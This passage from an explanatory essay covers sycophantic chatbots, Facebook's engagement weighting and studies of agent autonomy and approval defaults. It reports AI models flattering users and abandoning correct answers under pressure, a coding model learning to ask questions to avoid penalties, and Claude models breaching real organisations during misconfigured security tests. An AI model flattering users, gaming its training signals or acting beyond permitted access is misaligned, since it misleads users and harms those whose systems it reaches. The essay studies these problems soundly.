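In 2018, Facebook reorganised its ranking around "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked company documents, that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction (including an angry face) five and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content, the Washington Post reported from the same leak. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for anger in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less violent content, and their activity did not change.

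The extra weight on anger had apparently not even increased use by the time Facebook removed it. Facebook took more than two years to correct the weighting, compared with a few days for ChatGPT's flattery. This may be partly because users can easily recognise a flattering reply but can't see the weights that put angry posts in their feeds.

### Whether people prefer assistants that flatter them

OpenAI withdrew its update too quickly to learn whether people would keep liking it. Experiments give a better idea of how flattery affects approval and judgement.

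Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about quarrels. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the flattering version, with the first two rows in points on a seven-point scale:

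| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It again finds that a single conversation with such a chatbot makes people less willing to make amends.

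The results for imagined quarrels are easier to interpret as harm because outsiders had agreed on who was wrong. With real quarrels, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But in the imagined quarrels, the comparison reply told people they were wrong, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated the two with a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Their main experiment had 1,364 participants and lasted three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth had no chatbot. Participants with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and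 felt better afterwards.

People in the flattered group were also less satisfied with their social lives. They rated their real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that friends and relatives may have seemed less satisfying because the chatbot had come so close to matching them. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the flattered group the gap was only 0.13.

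A user vote would not reveal any of this. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. If OpenAI lets users pick a personality, many may pick something like the one it withdrew. They would at least be choosing explicitly, but they would be judging how conversations feel before anyone knows the results of following the advice.

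Users can also approve of an assistant that has become much less reliable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter gently and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. A simulated user then argued repeatedly for wrong answers to factual questions. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, the gentle flatterer 44.7% and the strong flatterer 8.7%. On questions without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the instructions had mainly changed how readily the model gave in to the user.

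Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, and people found it less respectful than any of the others. The strong flatterer's ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary model's.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so these participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have objected to how it disagreed with them. If so, a developer could make an honest assistant more popular by making it more tactful.

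In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them using the model's feedback. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Another language model scored their final quality, which did not differ significantly between the accuracy-first version and the ordinary model. The confidence interval for the accuracy-first version's advantage runs from -0.13 to 0.18 points, so any benefit from franker feedback on a short email was small. Flattery probably matters more when a draft has a serious mistake.

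In one of their automatic tests, the model gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, sometimes after the user had said that she really liked them. The ordinary model's feedback was more positive after that remark in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the accuracy-first version's in 65.2%. If the film agent behaved like the ordinary model, it would tend to praise a film that a viewer said she liked the look of, repeating her own enthusiasm as if it were a second opinion.

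### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might be undermining users' judgement. An automatic tool flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left Claude to make moral judgements or take actions that depended on the users' values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

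In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up votes than usual. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave riskier replies higher scores. Risky conversations are so rare that an overall average would hide the problem, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

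The votes came from users who chose to vote, and their conversations may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may want to defer to someone else, which is not always a mistake. But in roughly 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it. One wrote that "it wasn't me". Users who had acted on false beliefs, by contrast, mostly kept believing them.

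This limits what a company can learn by asking users later. A day's delay helps when the user discovers the problem herself, as she does with a dull film or a message that starts an argument, but not when she never finds out that the advice was wrong.

### How much autonomy users grant

Usage records also show how much people let agents do on their own. The largest set comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models.

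By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Experienced users do this more often, and they also interrupt the agent more often:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop paying attention. It also resembles the gradual transfer of control that Maes and Kozierok hoped for in 1993.

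However, the same figures could arise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that out of 100 new users, 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 get tired of approving things and leave, 20 of the remaining 50 use automatic approval, so the rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. Following the same people over time would rule this out. Anthropic also notes that some users may have wanted automatic approval all along and only later changed the default, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

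Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a classification of its stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Frequent questions are not proof of good judgement, since Cursor's Composer learned to ask them to avoid penalties.

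Anthropic also concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models, the product and the staff's skill could all have changed during those months, so the records don't show that users would have done equally well with fewer interventions from the start.

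### Risky and irreversible actions

In the sample of single actions, 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a rule requiring approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic had Claude make these judgements and says Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

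The low share of irreversible actions (0.8%) is reassuring, but the share of tasks that include one could be much higher. An agent might read 100 files and then send one email that it can't take back. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 50 actions would have about a 33% chance of including at least one. The whole sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Groups of actions involving automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while repairs to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk. Someone trading her own savings might consider the trading riskier than the repairs. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it treats the scores as rough comparisons.

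We can learn little from these figures about agents that choose things for consumers. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and e-commerce no more than a few per cent. Restaurant reservations, perhaps the closest match to the film agent's rentals, scored about 3 or 4 for autonomy, which means the agents mostly carried out small, specific requests. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because users can test it before they release it. People may therefore not supervise a film agent the way programmers supervise a coding agent.

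### Agents that traded for their users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) went further and let agents buy and sell real belongings without consulting their users. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend in an office marketplace, where it posted offers, negotiated and closed deals for a week.

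The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Most of the employees said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent judged his taste very well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A film agent can make a similar mistake by recommending a film the viewer loved at a friend's house last week, though this wastes an evening at most. Either agent could avoid the mistake by asking the user one question.

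Anthropic also ran a hidden experiment. It ran the market four times in parallel, with only one version determining the real exchanges. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The stronger model had these effects:

| | Effect of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
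| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not significant |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. Yet users rated the two models almost identically on fairness, at 4.05 and 4.06. On this scale, 1 means unfair to one party and 7 means unfair to the other, so an average near 4 could also come from a mix of deals that were unfair to one party and deals that were unfair to the other.

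Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but the survey was too small to establish this. The significance test implies a margin of error of about half a point on the satisfaction estimate, so the data are compatible with a modest real difference. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker's. That split could easily be due to chance or to a real preference. These people could compare results from all four markets, whereas people in ordinary use see only the deals their own agent made and are even less likely to notice that another agent would have done better.

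An agent can visibly follow a user's instructions without getting the result the user hoped for. One agent played an exasperated cowboy throughout its bargaining, as its user had asked, but people who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they had free money to spend, which may help explain their enthusiasm. The experiment also had no group whose members bargained for themselves or approved each deal, so its results can be used to compare two models but not to tell whether handing over the bargaining was a good idea.

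### Permissions and access

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran agents without any human intervention, which it doesn't recommend doing in the real world. It also says policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make transactions on people's behalf don't yet exist. Default settings therefore matter a great deal. Claude Code's requirement that users approve each action is a cautious default for software, and a shopping or film agent could require approval only for payments, subscriptions and messages to other people.

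A task's label is a poor guide to where such limits belong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Although tests are supposed to be harmless, these agents could reach real systems, as could a film recommendation agent with access to its viewer's inbox.

### Records without a comparison group

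Suppose a streaming service lets members decide whether its film agent starts films without asking. Half the members are easy-going, and 90% of their evenings go well whether or not the agent asks. The other half are particular, and 60% of their evenings go well when the agent asks, compared with 50% when it doesn't.

If 80% of the easy-going members turn on automatic starting but only 20% of the particular ones do, then in the service's records 82% of evenings will go well with automatic starting and 66% without it. The engineers might conclude that members are happier when the agent doesn't ask, and turn the feature on for everyone. But if the service assigned the feature at random, 70% of evenings would go well with it and 75% without it, because automatic starting makes no difference to the easy-going members and spoils one evening in ten for the particular ones.
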